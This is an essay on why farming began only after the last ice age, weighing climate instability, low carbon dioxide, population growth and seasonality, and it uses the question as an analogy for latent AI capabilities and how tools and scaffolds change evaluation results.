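# Latent Capability and Enabling Conditions: What the Late Origin of Farming Suggests About AI Capability Overhangs

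## The long delay before farming and the question it raises about AI

A latent capability is something that a person, group or machine could do under conditions within reach but does not do under present ones. For example, a trained pianist in a house without a piano has a latent capability to play. The piano is an enabling condition, which is an outside circumstance that is needed to use the capability but does not supply the skill.

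Farming may be the largest example of latent capability in human history. People with skeletons like ours hunted and gathered for more than 200,000 years. Then, within about the last 12,000 years, groups on several continents that had no contact with one another began growing plants and keeping animals. One explanation is that people had long been able to farm, but conditions had not allowed it. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers see something similar on a smaller scale and over a shorter time. A model that fails at a task one day may succeed the next because an engineer has connected it to a tool, without changing the model itself. This unused ability is commonly called a capability overhang.

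### From the first modern skeletons to the first fields

The length of the delay depends on which fossils count as the first modern humans. The oldest candidates come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco and the pan-African origin* (2017) puts them at 315,000 years old, give or take 34,000, and describes a face, jaw and teeth much like those of later people but a more primitive braincase. Anthropologists agree more widely that two Ethiopian finds, Omo I and the Herto fossils, are modern. Both have the tall skull vault and chin of people today. The Herto fossils are about 160,000 years old. For Omo I, Vidal, Lane and colleagues (2022), in *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa*, matched the chemistry of a layer of volcanic ash above the remains to an eruption of the Shala volcano, some 350 kilometres away. They dated crystals from that eruption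 to 233,000 years ago, give or take 22,000. The ash fell after the person died, so this is a minimum age for the remains.

Dates like these move. The usual figure for Omo I had been 197,000. Ecker, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Non-analog environments supported early Homo sapiens in southern Africa*, who place the emergence of the species shortly before 300,000 years ago, re-dated the sediments around a skull from Florisbad in South Africa. They arrived at somewhere between 212,000 and 154,000 years, where an earlier measurement on a tooth had given 259,000. Shifts of that size matter a great deal for the history of the species and very little here. The delay comes to roughly 220,000 years if the count starts with Omo I, and to 300,000 if it starts with Jebel Irhoud. (Bones show anatomy. Whether the minds were also like ours is a separate dispute.)

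The repeated ice ages of the Pleistocene epoch took up much of that time. The last one ran from about 109,000 to 12,000 years ago, according to *Regional patterns of postglacial changes in the Palearctic mammalian diversity*. *Mountain glacier extents at the Last Glacial Maximum* puts the greatest volume of ice between 26,000 and 19,000 years ago. The warmer and steadier Holocene followed. In *The Global Stratotype Section and Point (GSSP)*, Walker, Johnsen and colleagues (2008) dated its start to 11,700 years before AD 2000, give or take 99, by counting yearly layers in an ice core from central Greenland. Archaeologists count back from 1950 instead, and some round the result to 11,600. The change was abrupt, at least in Greenland, where the International Commission on Stratigraphy's *GSSP for Holocene Stage* reports that dust in the ice fell tenfold and that yearly snowfall doubled within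 a decade or two.

On this scale, farming follows almost immediately. In March 2009, twenty-two specialists met for six days in Yucatán to compare evidence from most of the places where farming began. *The Origins of Agriculture* (Price and Bar-Yosef, 2011) gives the earliest dates for domesticated species, meaning plants and animals whose bodies or genes had changed because they lived alongside people.

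| Region | Plants (years ago) | Animals (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | 11,500 | 10,500 |
| China | millet 10,000; rice more than 7,000 | no date given |
| South America | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Mexico | maize 9,000 | no date given |
| Africa | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| New Guinea | more than 7,000 | no date given |
| Eastern North America | 5,000 | no date given |

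People in seven of the eight regions had domesticated at least one species by 7,000 years ago, and no region has a firm date before 11,500 years ago. Price and Bar-Yosef call the timing of the first domesticates an "eerie synchronicity", which is fair if it doesn't mean the same century. The first domesticated plants in eastern North America came 6,500 years after the first in Southwest Asia. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, see two bursts, one between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago and another between 7,000 and 4,000, with most of the species they list in the later one. So whatever had held farming back did not end everywhere at once, but 6,500 years is under 3 percent of the delay that came before. Dogs are the exception, since people had domesticated them before the Holocene began, though specialists dispute where and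 how long before.

Counts of the independent origins of farming range from seven to twenty-two. *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* lists eight regions, but two of them, the Middle East and the Fertile Crescent, overlap, which leaves seven distinct regions. Price and Bar-Yosef count at least ten, and Larson and colleagues at least eleven. The highest count comes from *22 independent or nearly independent centers of plant domestication*, a December 2025 map from New York University's Institute for the Study of the Ancient World.

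Estimates differ largely because people count differently. China is one region or two, depending on whether millet in the north and rice further south count separately. People may also disagree about whether to include a plant that fed only one valley. The hardest part is telling whether a people domesticated a local plant on their own or after seeing a neighbour's fields. The method also matters. *Management and Utilization of Plant Genetic Resources for a Sustainable Agriculture* describes how Nikolai Vavilov, the Russian agronomist who proposed eight centres in 1926, looked for regions with many varieties of a crop, its wild relatives, and a long history of cultivation. This led him to suggest that Ethiopians had domesticated barley and lentils independently. Later work disproved that, although coffee and the cereal t'ef do seem to have originated there, according to Gillis, Dal Corso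 and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling domestication*. The low count is enough for the argument about timing, because seven separate starts are already too many to attribute to one lucky idea.

### What a date for farming actually dates

"The first farming" can refer to several events, and they may lie thousands of years apart. Gathering means taking wild food where it grows. Cultivation means preparing soil and planting in it, and the seed may be entirely wild. Domestication is a change in the plant or animal itself. (Specialists also speak of management, for people who control a wild species to some degree without planting it, and Price and Bar-Yosef keep the word agriculture for communities that get most of their diet from farming or herding.)

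Domestication has no generally accepted definition. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) collected about fifty published definitions in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*. They insist on distinguishing cultivation, which is a human activity, from domestication, which is an evolutionary change in an organism. People can cultivate a plant for a long time without changing it, and a plant can evolve the traits of a domesticated species without anyone cultivating it.

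Wild wheat shows how the gap arises. A ripe wild ear breaks apart and drops its grain, which is how the plant sows itself. Someone who harvests with a sickle misses the fallen grain and takes home the grain still attached. If people replant some of that harvest, each new field has slightly more plants that hold on to their grain, without anybody intending it. The archaeological record suggests that this change was much slower than the 100 to 200 years some researchers have argued it could take. Larson and colleagues give 2,000 to 4,000 years for plants that hold on to their grain to take over completely in wheat, barley and rice. For much of that time people tended fields of what looked like wild cereals, which archaeologists infer from large stores of grain and the seeds of weeds that grow on tilled land.

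Other crops may have changed faster. A farmer picks squashes one at a time and can keep seed from the ones worth eating. One American squash had lost its bitterness by 9,200 years ago, within about 800 years of the first sign of its domestication. The delay between first planting and domestication may therefore be very different for squash and wheat, so regional differences in the date of the earliest domesticated crop may partly reflect which crop was grown, as well as when planting began.

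The gap between first sowing and domestication makes it harder to match the start of farming to the change in climate. A domesticated grain from 11,500 years ago dates from just after the Holocene began, but the first sowing that led to it may have happened earlier, while the climate was still cold. *Let's go fishing* cites new evidence that pushes cultivation before domestication back into the late Pleistocene, though its wording doesn't separate cultivation from gathering wild grain, and gathering in an ice age would be much less surprising. Dates can also move later. Gillis and colleagues have millet in northern China evolving toward its domesticated form by 6,500 years ago, and rice around 6,000, whereas Price and Bar-Yosef had 10,000 for millet. Newer evidence may explain some of the difference, and some probably comes from disagreement over what counts as domesticated.

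### People, surroundings, or something slow

None of this uncertainty removes the puzzle. Either the people changed, or their surroundings did, or something that builds up slowly was finally complete.

If a late change in the human mind made farming possible, that change must have appeared in Mexico, China and New Guinea, in populations that had separated long before. An essay in The Conversation rejects this explanation because all living groups have similar intelligence, so the ability must be older than their separation, which the essay dates to around 300,000 years ago. Archaeologists still disagree about when modern minds first appeared.

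The next possible explanation is people's surroundings, especially the climate, which turned warm and steady shortly before the first domesticated crops. But the world had warmed before, including around 125,000 and 200,000 years ago, and according to The Conversation, no farming followed. Surroundings also affect whether people have a reason to farm. Farming is hard work for food that arrives months later, if at all, so a band with plenty of game might have known that seeds grow and still seen no point in planting any.

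The slow change could have been a build-up of knowledge about plants, of tools for harvesting and storing, or of population. It could also have been a decline in large animals as hunters killed them off. These explanations need no sudden outside event, but it is hard to see why separate processes on separate continents should all have finished within a few thousand years of each other after running for two hundred thousand. A mixed explanation, in which a change in the surroundings started a slow process that took a different length of time in each place, avoids some of these problems. The specialists in Yucatán did not agree on why farming began, or even on whether the causes were global or local. Gillis and colleagues think that no single cause can fit all the places where it began, which range from tropical forest to high mountains.

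### Models, agents, scaffolds and evaluations

With AI the two sides are easier to tell apart, because the model is one piece of software and its surroundings are mostly other software.

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, which then stay fixed until the developers train it again. In a chat without tools, the model can answer what a person types, but it cannot open a file, look anything up or run a program.

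An agent is a model that works toward a goal over many steps. Suppose a user asks one to find out why a website is down. The model writes a request to read the error log. Other software fetches the log and returns it as text. The model reads the log and writes its next request, perhaps to correct a line in a file and restart the server. This continues until the site works or time runs out.

That other software is the scaffold, which engineers also call a harness. It feeds the model its context, runs the tools the model calls and controls when the work continues or stops. Scaffolds range from a few dozen lines of code to large products with a memory that lasts between sessions and several copies of the model checking each other's work. The scaffold is part of the setting, which means everything around a model when it works: the wording of the request, the tools, the time and the amount of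 text it may use, and the other agents and people it deals with.

The setting a model works in can greatly affect what it can do. One example is finding the SHA-256 code of a sentence. SHA-256 is a standard recipe that turns any text into a string of 64 characters, which programmers use to check that a file has not changed. The recipe takes well over a thousand small operations on binary numbers, and one slip ruins the result. In a bare chat, a model that answers straight off will typically produce 64 plausible but wrong characters. If the same model can run code, it gets the right answer by writing two or three lines of Python, without any retraining. The computer does the arithmetic, but the model has to write the right program, which a person who cannot program could not do.

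An evaluation tests what a model can do on set tasks in a stated setting. Testers might give a model 500 programming problems, with an hour and a fixed set of tools for each, and publish the share it solves. That share depends on both the model and the setting. On the SHA-256 task, a model might score zero in a bare chat and full marks when it can run code. Both scores would be accurate, but it would be a mistake to read the zero as a fact about the model alone. Similarly, an observer who toured the world 20,000 years ago, near the peak of the last ice age, would presumably have found no farms, and could not have told from their absence whether people were unable to farm or merely did not. When a people or a program suddenly does something for the first time, has it gained a new ability, or have conditions changed so that it now uses one it already had?

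## Did ice-age climate make farming impossible?

The most detailed case that the environment held farming back is *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, by three University of California researchers (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001). It argues that nobody could have developed farming during the last ice age, and that once the ice age ended, farming was bound to take over in the long run wherever the land could support it. In UC Davis' *Cold Planet Stopped Agriculture From Developing*, Bettinger said, "Agriculture developed when the climate became dramatically nicer."

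On this account, ice-age farming was impossible in the sense that the climate never stayed stable long enough for people to move from gathering some wild plants to living off a few crops. A grain of barley planted 25,000 years ago would presumably still have sprouted. The argument therefore depends as much on how fast people change their habits as on the climate.

### Dry, short of carbon dioxide and never steady

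Much of the climate evidence comes from the same Greenland ice that is used to date the start of the Holocene. The oxygen in each layer varies with temperature, and the calcium varies with the amount of dust, which blows in from dry regions. In ice up to 80,000 years old, researchers can identify events that lasted little more than a decade. The ice age was dusty, and temperatures repeatedly jumped up or down, stayed there for centuries and jumped back, with shorter spikes as well. *Can Marshall plus Malthus explain the evolution of ancient societies?* (Bowles and Bogaard, 2023) reports that between 40,000 and 15,000 years ago, the gap between the highest and lowest average temperatures within a hundred years was typically about 2.15°C, compared with about 0.84°C in the Holocene.

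Ice-age Greenland was too cold to farm, but records from warmer regions also suggest large climate swings. Sediment from the sea floor off Santa Barbara, California, suggests that water temperature swung by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Richerson and colleagues cite similar swings in the Arabian Sea monsoon and in pollen from southern Italy.

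They then consider how such a climate would have affected farmers. Even now, weather destroys about 10 percent of a country's crops, and perhaps 10 to 40 percent in individual Mexican states. If the ice age made weather at farming latitudes more variable by as much as it did in Greenland, the kind of flood or drought that now comes once a century might have come once a decade, and farmers would have faced crippling losses in most years. This estimate depends heavily on the comparison with Greenland, which is hard to check because few records from farming latitudes are as detailed as the ice. Stored grain can feed a village through a winter but not through a run of bad years. Foragers could cope better by switching foods, as the acorn gatherers of California did when their preferred oak failed and they turned to a less favoured kind. In the ice age, eating whatever was plentiful that year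 would have made more sense than depending on a single grass.

Plants also had less of the carbon dioxide they need to grow. The air held about 190 parts per million during the last ice age, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene. Fossil leaves from the ice age have more pores, which let in more carbon dioxide but also let out more water, a disadvantage in a dry climate. Two models of plant growth at the coldest point put the carbon stored on land at 33 and 60 percent below the Holocene level. *Uncooling the planet* reports that experiments on the wild ancestors of crops consistently find strong limits on growth at 180 to 200 parts per million. But according to *Seed size effects on plant establishment under low atmospheric CO2*, scarce carbon dioxide over the past few million years may also have favoured plants with large seeds, which are the ones that early farmers would have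 noticed.

Richerson and colleagues admit that they cannot tell whether drought, low carbon dioxide or climate swings did the most to prevent farming. Their one clue is that carbon dioxide began rising two or three thousand years before temperatures did, and kept rising through the Younger Dryas, a final period of cold, unstable climate from about 12,900 to 11,600 years ago. If low carbon dioxide had been the only obstacle, people should have relied increasingly on plants during those centuries. In the Levant, the land along the eastern Mediterranean, they seem to have relied on them less.

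Much older evidence comes from Ghar-e Boof, a cave in Iran. Riehl, Karakaya and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualizing wild cereal harvesting at Middle Palaeolithic Ghar-e Boof*, describe a layer there between 72,000 and 81,000 years old. It contained the remains of 18,697 spikelets of wild wheat, the small husked units that make up an ear, which account for 95 percent of the layer's plant remains. Carbon dioxide then stood at 225 to 250 parts per million, a level it did not reach again for some 70,000 years. As it fell and the climate became unstable, the wheat dwindled and then disappeared from the cave for good. This is only one cave, and the gatherers were probably Neanderthals, but the pattern is what one would expect if climate determined whether wild cereals were worth gathering. The find also weakens the claim of Richerson and colleagues that nobody relied heavily on plants in the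 Pleistocene.

The newest study of where the plants grew, however, concludes that they suited cold, dry conditions and did not at first benefit when the climate improved. In *Biogeography of crop progenitors and wild plant resources in the terminal Pleistocene*, Roe and Arranz-Otaegui (2026) trained a model on the present-day ranges of 65 plant species found at early farming sites in West Asia, then used simulations of past climate to estimate where each could have grown. The average estimated range shrank by about 25 percent between the end of the Pleistocene and the early Holocene. But the model was erratic at predicting which species archaeologists find at particular sites, and a plant can grow in fewer places while bearing more grain, or bearing it more reliably, in each. The study also starts 14,700 years ago, when the climate had already warmed considerably, so it doesn't compare the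 Holocene with the depth of the ice age.

### The rate condition

Even a wildly unstable climate has good stretches. Why did nobody start farming in one of those?

Richerson and colleagues argue that the ice-age climate changed too often for people to develop farming, which is a slow process. Plant foods are generally low in protein and often contain toxins, so people who give up much of their meat have to find substitutes, such as beans and lentils, and learn how to prepare them. They also have to rearrange the year around harvests. The work that women usually did becomes more important relative to men's hunting, and such social arrangements change slowly. During the ice age, each change of climate made plant species shift their ranges, and the next change came before they had settled. A band could spend generations learning about a grass only for it to disappear from the area.

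The rate condition is that favourable conditions must last longer than it takes to develop the practice they allow. Three months of good weather are enough to grow barley, but inventing barley farming takes far longer.

The climate explanation requires farming to develop slowly compared with the climate swings of the ice age, or people would have farmed during the mild spells. Farming must also develop quickly compared with the whole time that modern people lived in the ice age, or they might not have finished when it ended. The figures meet both requirements. The swings lasted from about a decade to about a millennium. At Jarmo, an early farming village in the Zagros foothills, the change from undemanding hunting and gathering to settled farming was quick, but it still took some 4,000 years. Ten thousand years of Holocene were enough for people almost everywhere to develop either farming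 or intensive plant gathering, except in the coldest places with the fewest plants. By the end of the ice age, people with what Richerson and colleagues regard as fully modern minds had lived in it for about 30,000 years.

This argument has a weakness, because people may not have needed all of the 4,000 years they took at Jarmo. If they spent much of that time content with wild food, people in a hurry might have managed in a thousand years, and some of the ice age's mild spells might have been long enough. Richerson and colleagues think that small moves toward plant foods and back again were common in the Pleistocene, but they rule out anyone getting far toward farming.

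### Why population did not build up slowly

An older explanation for the late start of farming is population growth. The archaeologist Mark Cohen argued in 1977 that the world's population grew slowly through the ice age until, around 11,600 years ago, there were too many people to feed by hunting and gathering. Richerson and colleagues reply that populations grow far too quickly to have taken that long to reach this limit.

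They use the logistic equation, a standard model of a population that grows fast when resources are plentiful and stops when they run out:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the density of people, K is the density the land can support, and r is the yearly growth rate when nothing is scarce. The ratio N/K, written z, measures population pressure. At 0 there is none, and at 1 the population cannot grow at all. Solving the equation gives the time it takes to get from a starting pressure z₀ to a later pressure z:

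time = (1/r) [ln(z/(1 − z)) − ln(z₀/(1 − z₀))]

A population that begins at 1 percent of what the land can support and can grow by 1 percent a year reaches 99 percent in about 920 years. That is the difference between ln(0.99/0.01), about 4.6, and ln(0.01/0.99), about −4.6, divided by the growth rate (9.2/0.01). Even an invention that doubles the capacity of the land gives only a short reprieve. The population is then at about half of the new capacity, and it returns to 99 percent in about 460 years.

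One sceptical archaeologist objected that people first had to fill all of Asia, so the three calculated how long that would take too. They started with 10,000 people in an Old World of roughly 100 million square kilometres, with room for one forager per square kilometre, which is generous. The starting pressure is 10,000 divided by 100 million, or 0.0001. The second logarithm becomes about −9.2 and the difference about 13.8, which gives a time of about 1,400 years. Starting with a hundredth of the people relative to capacity adds only about 460 years, because growth compounds. In any one place pressure builds sooner, because people fill the land behind an advancing frontier long before the frontier reaches the far coast.

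The result holds at much lower growth rates. At 0.1 percent a year, the two estimates become about 9,200 and 13,800 years, still well short of 30,000. Filling the Old World would take the full 30,000 years only if growth were below 0.05 percent a year. Real growth may well have been that slow at times, with bad centuries wiping out the gains of good ones, but then climate would again be the explanation for the delay.

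So a shortage of land was probably an old and ordinary condition, which means it cannot explain why farming began when it did. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* (Richerson, Boyd and Efferson, 2024) describes human populations rising steadily from about 50,000 years ago. This is compatible with the earlier calculation if better tools kept raising the number of people the land could support and populations kept growing to that limit. The calculation rules out the slow filling of a fixed space, but not a slow build-up of skill or a slow loss of game. Against the build-up of skill, Richerson and colleagues argue that people made little visible progress toward farming in 30,000 years and then developed it in 4,000. *Through Time and Across Traits* (August 2026) proposes testing the loss of game by checking whether farming began where large prey had recently disappeared, rather than simply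 when the climate settled down.

### The competitive ratchet and the people who never farmed

In the second half of their 2001 argument, Richerson and colleagues describe what happens once farming becomes possible. A group that intensifies, meaning it gets more food from the same land, can support more people there. Its neighbours can copy it, sell their land, move away or fight a larger enemy. Even peaceful farmers hunt the surrounding game until too little is left for people who live by hunting. Richerson and colleagues call this a competitive ratchet because each step toward intensification makes it harder for anyone nearby to go back.

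The ratchet also makes the absence of ice-age farms fairly good evidence that nobody got farming to last in that period, although it doesn't rule out a garden that failed after a few seasons. Farming later spread from the Near East to the Atlantic coast of Europe in about 4,000 years. If any group on a large landmass had established it for good 25,000 years ago, it should also have spread and left traces that archaeologists could hardly miss.

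California and Australia are the obvious problem for the climate explanation. Both had people, long stretches of Holocene climate and, in places, land that later proved excellent for crops, but neither had farming before Europeans came. Richerson and colleagues answer that both were moving toward farming. In California, stones for grinding small seeds became important after 4,500 years ago, acorns became important after 2,800 years ago, and small seeds came back alongside acorns after 1,200 years ago. In Australia, intensive foraging began about 3,500 years ago. The process could be very slow. In Japan, people lived in settled villages, depended heavily on plants and made enormous amounts of pottery by 11,000 years ago, but their first certain domesticates date from after about 3,000 years ago.

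(A news item in Archaeology's *How Did Climate Impact the Origins of Farming?* (2021) puts the start of Japanese farming at around 14,000 years ago, just as the climate around Lake Suigetsu steadied. That would be a wonderful confirmation, but it is hard to square with such late domesticates.)

The answer about California is reasonable but makes the theory hard to test. Richerson and colleagues list many factors that can delay farming in a region, including geography, disease, a lack of suitable plants, social institutions and belief. So many factors can account for almost any starting date, and "compulsory in the long run" is compatible with 11,000 years without farming. A better test is whether societies rarely give farming up, as the theory predicts. Some did in parts of the Great Basin of North America after about 1,000 years ago, and in southern Sweden between 2,400 and 1,800 years ago,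 but such cases are few.

In 2024 Richerson and colleagues also drew attention to evidence that competition favored farming only weakly at first. Early farming populations in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the Levant to Iraq, grew about as fast as hunter-gatherer populations in western North America. Farmers' population advantage is hard to detect before the middle of the Holocene. Competition may explain why farming eventually spread to most of the world's usable land, but it explains less well why the first few villages adopted it.

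### Earlier warm periods and warm places

People did not farm during the last warm period before ours, which began about 130,000 years ago. If a warm climate was the missing condition, why didn't farming begin then?

Richerson and colleagues' first reply is that the earlier warm periods were different. Ice from Vostok in Antarctica shows that each of the last four began with a short, sharp peak of warmth, whereas the Holocene has been a long plateau. A Greenland core suggests that the last warm period was also less steady, although a second core drilled nearby conflicts with it. They also report evidence against this reply. Carbon dioxide was higher in the three previous warm periods than in the Holocene, and in the most recent one it stayed high for about 20,000 years. Some northern records suggest that the climate was stable from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago, which, judging by the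 Holocene, should have been long enough for farming to begin.

Their other reply is that people 125,000 years ago did not yet think and behave as later people did. If that is right, the ability to farm went unused for perhaps the last 30,000 years of the ice age, and climate alone does not explain why no one farmed during the first 200,000 years of our species. Anyone who believes that people could have farmed all along has to identify what else was missing 125,000 years ago, when the climate was warm.

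The other difficulty is that people had lived for tens of thousands of years in regions near the Equator with climates similar to those of the Holocene, and had not farmed there, as Matranga points out in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, an economic study from 2024. Matranga's own explanation for farming is that the difference between summer and winter grew. A theory that cold held farming back does not explain the Equatorial evidence well. Richerson and colleagues have a partial explanation, because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere and was as scarce at the Equator as anywhere else. They also cite evidence that rainfall over the tropical Atlantic varied in step with Greenland's temperature. It is much less certain whether that was enough to stop farming everywhere in the tropics. Finding out would require tropical records as detailed as those from the Greenland ice. If they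 showed that the climate of some warm region had been steady for many thousands of years, the case would rest on carbon dioxide and drought.

### Did a cold spell push people into farming?

Other researchers accept that climate was decisive but think that a worsening climate started farming. During a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago, the Natufian people of the Levant settled in villages and harvested wild wheat and barley. The cold then returned in a period called the Younger Dryas. The archaeologist Ofer Bar-Yosef proposed that hardship led the Natufians to try planting, and the economists Gregory Dow and Clyde Reed have since turned this idea into a formal model.

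As Bowles and Bogaard explain it, the cold and drought made some places uninhabitable, so people crowded into the best ones that remained. With more gatherers on the same land, each additional one brought home less, until it was worth having some people plant instead. Dow and Reed argue that when the climate improved and the crowds dispersed, farmers kept farming rather than return to gathering because they had become good enough at it.

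The mechanism is ingenious, but Bowles and Bogaard doubt that it fits the evidence. The case for planting during the Younger Dryas depends on one site, Abu Hureyra in Syria, where excavators found seeds of plants that grow as weeds in ploughed land. Sue Colledge and James Conolly later argued that people had gathered those plants to eat, as their diet widened in hard times. Some of the supposed weeds become rarer at the site just when farming there is beyond doubt, although weeds of ploughed land would be expected to become more common. The crowded settlements that the mechanism predicts are also missing from the cold period. The very large ones appear along with farming, well after the cold ended. Dow and Reed also allow only a few centuries for improvement, which would have required very fast learning.

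Richerson and colleagues had already raised a broader objection. The last ice age had some fifteen similar swings from mild to harsh and back, and none of them produced farming. Most other regions took up farming later, without a cold spell as large as the Younger Dryas. Richerson and colleagues see it as an interruption, in which the Natufians went back to a more mobile life but kept some of their tools and habits, which made the next attempt easier.

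Separate evidence also suggests that farming began in good times rather than bad. *On the origins of agriculture, researchers uncover new clues* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2018) describes a model that predicts the population density of recent foraging societies from factors such as the productivity and stability of their environment, and then applies it to past climates. According to Seed World's report of the same title, farming arose where conditions were improving and populations were growing, and the results gave little support to the idea that people turned to it in desperation. This evidence is modest because the method assumes that foragers 12,000 years ago responded to their environment much as recent ones did.

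### When people began to till the soil

The dispute over the Younger Dryas depends on dates that have since been revised. A team led by Alexander Weide tested whether field weeds are a sign of cultivation. They surveyed the plants that grow among wild cereals in Israel, from the northern Negev to Galilee, and compared them with those in ploughed fields. Many of the weeds taken as signs of cultivation also grow well in untended wild stands.

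So the team looked at how weeds live rather than which species they are. Ploughing and weeding kill plants partway through the season, so tilled fields fill with plants that can recover. Species that flower over many months can come up again and still set seed, and some perennials can regrow from chopped roots. *A new functional ecological model reveals the nature of early plant management* (2022) reports that when the team applied this test to early villages, the ground looked like untilled grassland. University of Oxford's *A new ecological model to analyse agricultural disturbance throughout the Early Neolithic* adds that such grassland could have fed the first settled communities for more than 1,000 years. On this evidence, Bowles and Bogaard date the start of annual tillage in Southwest Asia to after about 8500 BCE, or some 10,500 years ago.

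The same test changed the interpretation of Ohalo II, a camp on the shore of the Sea of Galilee where people lived about 23,000 years ago, near the coldest part of the ice age. The site had looked like the best counterexample to the climate argument. PBS's *Agriculture may have started 11000 years earlier than we thought* reports that archaeologists recovered 150,000 seeds from 140 species, including wild oat, barley and emmer wheat, and 13 kinds of weed. *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* gives four reasons to think the inhabitants planted a little: the quantity of edible grasses, the weeds, an unusually high share of ears that had not shattered naturally, and early sickle blades. But Weide's team found that the weeds match those of untilled wild stands.

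That removes one of the four reasons, and two of the others are weak, since gatherers also bring home a lot of grass seed and can use sickles to harvest it. The unusual ears are harder to dismiss. But even if somebody at Ohalo II planted barley, the excavators found no evidence that the practice continued. A brief, failed trial in the middle of the ice age would be consistent with the theory that farming could not last in that climate.

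Newer evidence from Jordan supports the late date. Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, studied two villages, Sharara and el-Hemmeh, 25 kilometres apart. Between about 9400 and 8700 BCE, the weeds at both came from soil that people did not till every year. (One of the nine samples looked more like a ploughed field, but it was probably a mixture.) They also found that large grains, another traditional sign of cultivation, may only mean that the plants grew in a wet spot. At el-Hemmeh, the early wild barley grains were nearly as large as the domesticated ones from about 7500 to 7000 BCE. Carbon in the grains showed that the bigger ones had tended to grow with more water, which explained about a quarter of the variation in size.

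People may still have tended the plants by keeping grazing animals off good stands or scattering seed on bare patches, both of which Whitlam and colleagues think plausible. Lab Manager's *Crops Evolving Ten Millennia before Experts Thought* describes research by Robin Allaby of the University of Warwick, who calculated that gathering had begun to change einkorn wheat as much as 30,000 years ago. If so, the change was extremely slow, since the barley and emmer at the two Jordanian villages still shattered like wild plants some 20,000 years later. The late date for tillage would be more secure if an unconnected team tested it, because Amy Bogaard contributed to the 2022 study, the 2023 review and the 2026 paper.

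### What "immediately" means after the new dates

In their abstract, Richerson and colleagues wrote that the end of the ice age "was followed immediately" by new ways of living off plants in some areas. In Southwest Asia, tillage started after about 8500 BCE, so the first regular fields came more than 1,000 years after the Younger Dryas ended. Cereals that retain their grain became dominant there only between about 7500 and 6300 BCE, at least 2,000 years after the Younger Dryas. Price and Bar-Yosef dated the region's first domesticated plants to 11,500 years ago, which would then be about a thousand years too early.

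"Immediately" is still fair for the heavier use of plants that the three actually claimed, because villagers were harvesting wild cereals intensively soon after the climate settled. The word is wrong for farming, if farming means working the same soil every year.

The delay counts much more against the rival theory than against the climate theory. If cold and hunger in the Younger Dryas had driven people to plant, they should not have waited until a thousand good years had passed. The climate theory predicts a delay, because a steady climate only gives people the time to develop farming, which they then have to do. The length of the delay also fits the estimate from Jarmo. Roughly 4,000 years passed between the first Natufian villages, about 14,500 years ago, and the first tilled fields, and the Younger Dryas took up about 1,300 of those years.

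But if we exclude the Natufians and count only from the start of the Holocene, farming took little more than 1,000 years to develop. The longer mild spells in the ice age lasted about that long, so the theory depends on the Natufian head start being real. If excavators found a region where people went from ordinary foraging to tilled fields in a thousand years without such a head start, the rate condition would no longer explain why nobody had farmed before.

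## Other conditions that may have been missing

The Natufians lived in villages and stored wild grain thousands of years before anyone in Southwest Asia tilled a field. If later farmers needed village life and grain storage to come first, more than a steady climate had been missing.

The claim that the environment unlocked farming can mean three things. It can mean that people could not farm, because drought or frost would have ruined their crops too often for anyone to live on them, or that they had no reason to farm, because wild food took less work. It can also mean that they lacked a necessary step in between, such as settling in one place, storing food through the winter or owning what they planted.

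Richerson and colleagues mostly argue that people could not farm. The other two claims, that people had no reason to farm or that they lacked a necessary step, differ on how soon farming could begin. People who knew how to farm could start within a few seasons of its becoming worthwhile, but developing a missing step may take centuries, and a spell of good climate could end first. The claims also overlap, because a missing step can remove the reason to farm. For example, someone with no way to stop neighbours from eating the harvest has no reason to plant.

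### Moving or storing

Matranga thinks the missing step was settling down to store food, and that stronger seasons pushed people to do this. The Earth's tilt and orbit change slowly. About 22,000 years ago the tilt was smaller, and the northern summer came when the Earth was farthest from the sun, so summer and winter differed less. By 12,000 years ago, northern sunlight varied more over the year than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. The same orbital changes melted the ice, so on this account the end of the ice age and the start of farming had a common cause. This would also explain why people in warm places near the Equator didn't farm earlier, since they could find food all year and didn't need to store it.

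Matranga's model has one band of foragers, two places and two months. The hill yields 1 + s units of food in July and 1 − s in December, where s is the strength of the seasons. The valley yields nothing in July but 1 − s + g in December, where g is the extra winter food the band gets by moving. A band that moves eats 1 + s in July and 1 − s + g in December, but cannot store food. A band that settles on the hill loses the valley's food but can save its July surplus, so it eats 1 unit each month.

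The model measures how well off the band is by adding the logarithms of the two amounts. This makes a shortage hurt more than an equal surplus helps. Adding logarithms ranks the choices in the same order as multiplying the amounts, and a settled band's product is 1 × 1 = 1. Settling therefore wins when

(1 + s)(1 − s + g) < 1

With g = 0.1, the results are:

| Seasonality (s) | July food if moving | December food if moving | Product | Better choice |
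|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | keep moving |
| 0.37 | 1.37 | 0.73 | 1.00 | about equal |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | settle |

A moving band averages 1.05 units a month however strong the seasons are, because it gains in summer what it loses in winter. At s = 0.5 it settles even though its average falls to 1, because settling spares it a winter on 0.6. The switching point is s = (g + √(g² + 4g))/2. If moving gives more extra food, say g = 0.3, s has to exceed about 0.72 before the band settles. Bands should therefore settle sooner where every place within reach is bare at the same time of year than where a short walk leads to a different climate. The overall richness of the land makes no difference, since doubling every amount of food leaves the choice unchanged.

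The model assumes that stored food never spoils. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers*, uses modern data to estimate cereal storage losses at about 10 percent. A loss of that size would move the switching point in the example from 0.37 to about 0.43, so the assumption has little effect on the result.

The people in the model do not farm. Matranga argues that farming was much easier to develop once people lived beside their stored food all year, and that some settled groups were almost bound to develop it eventually.

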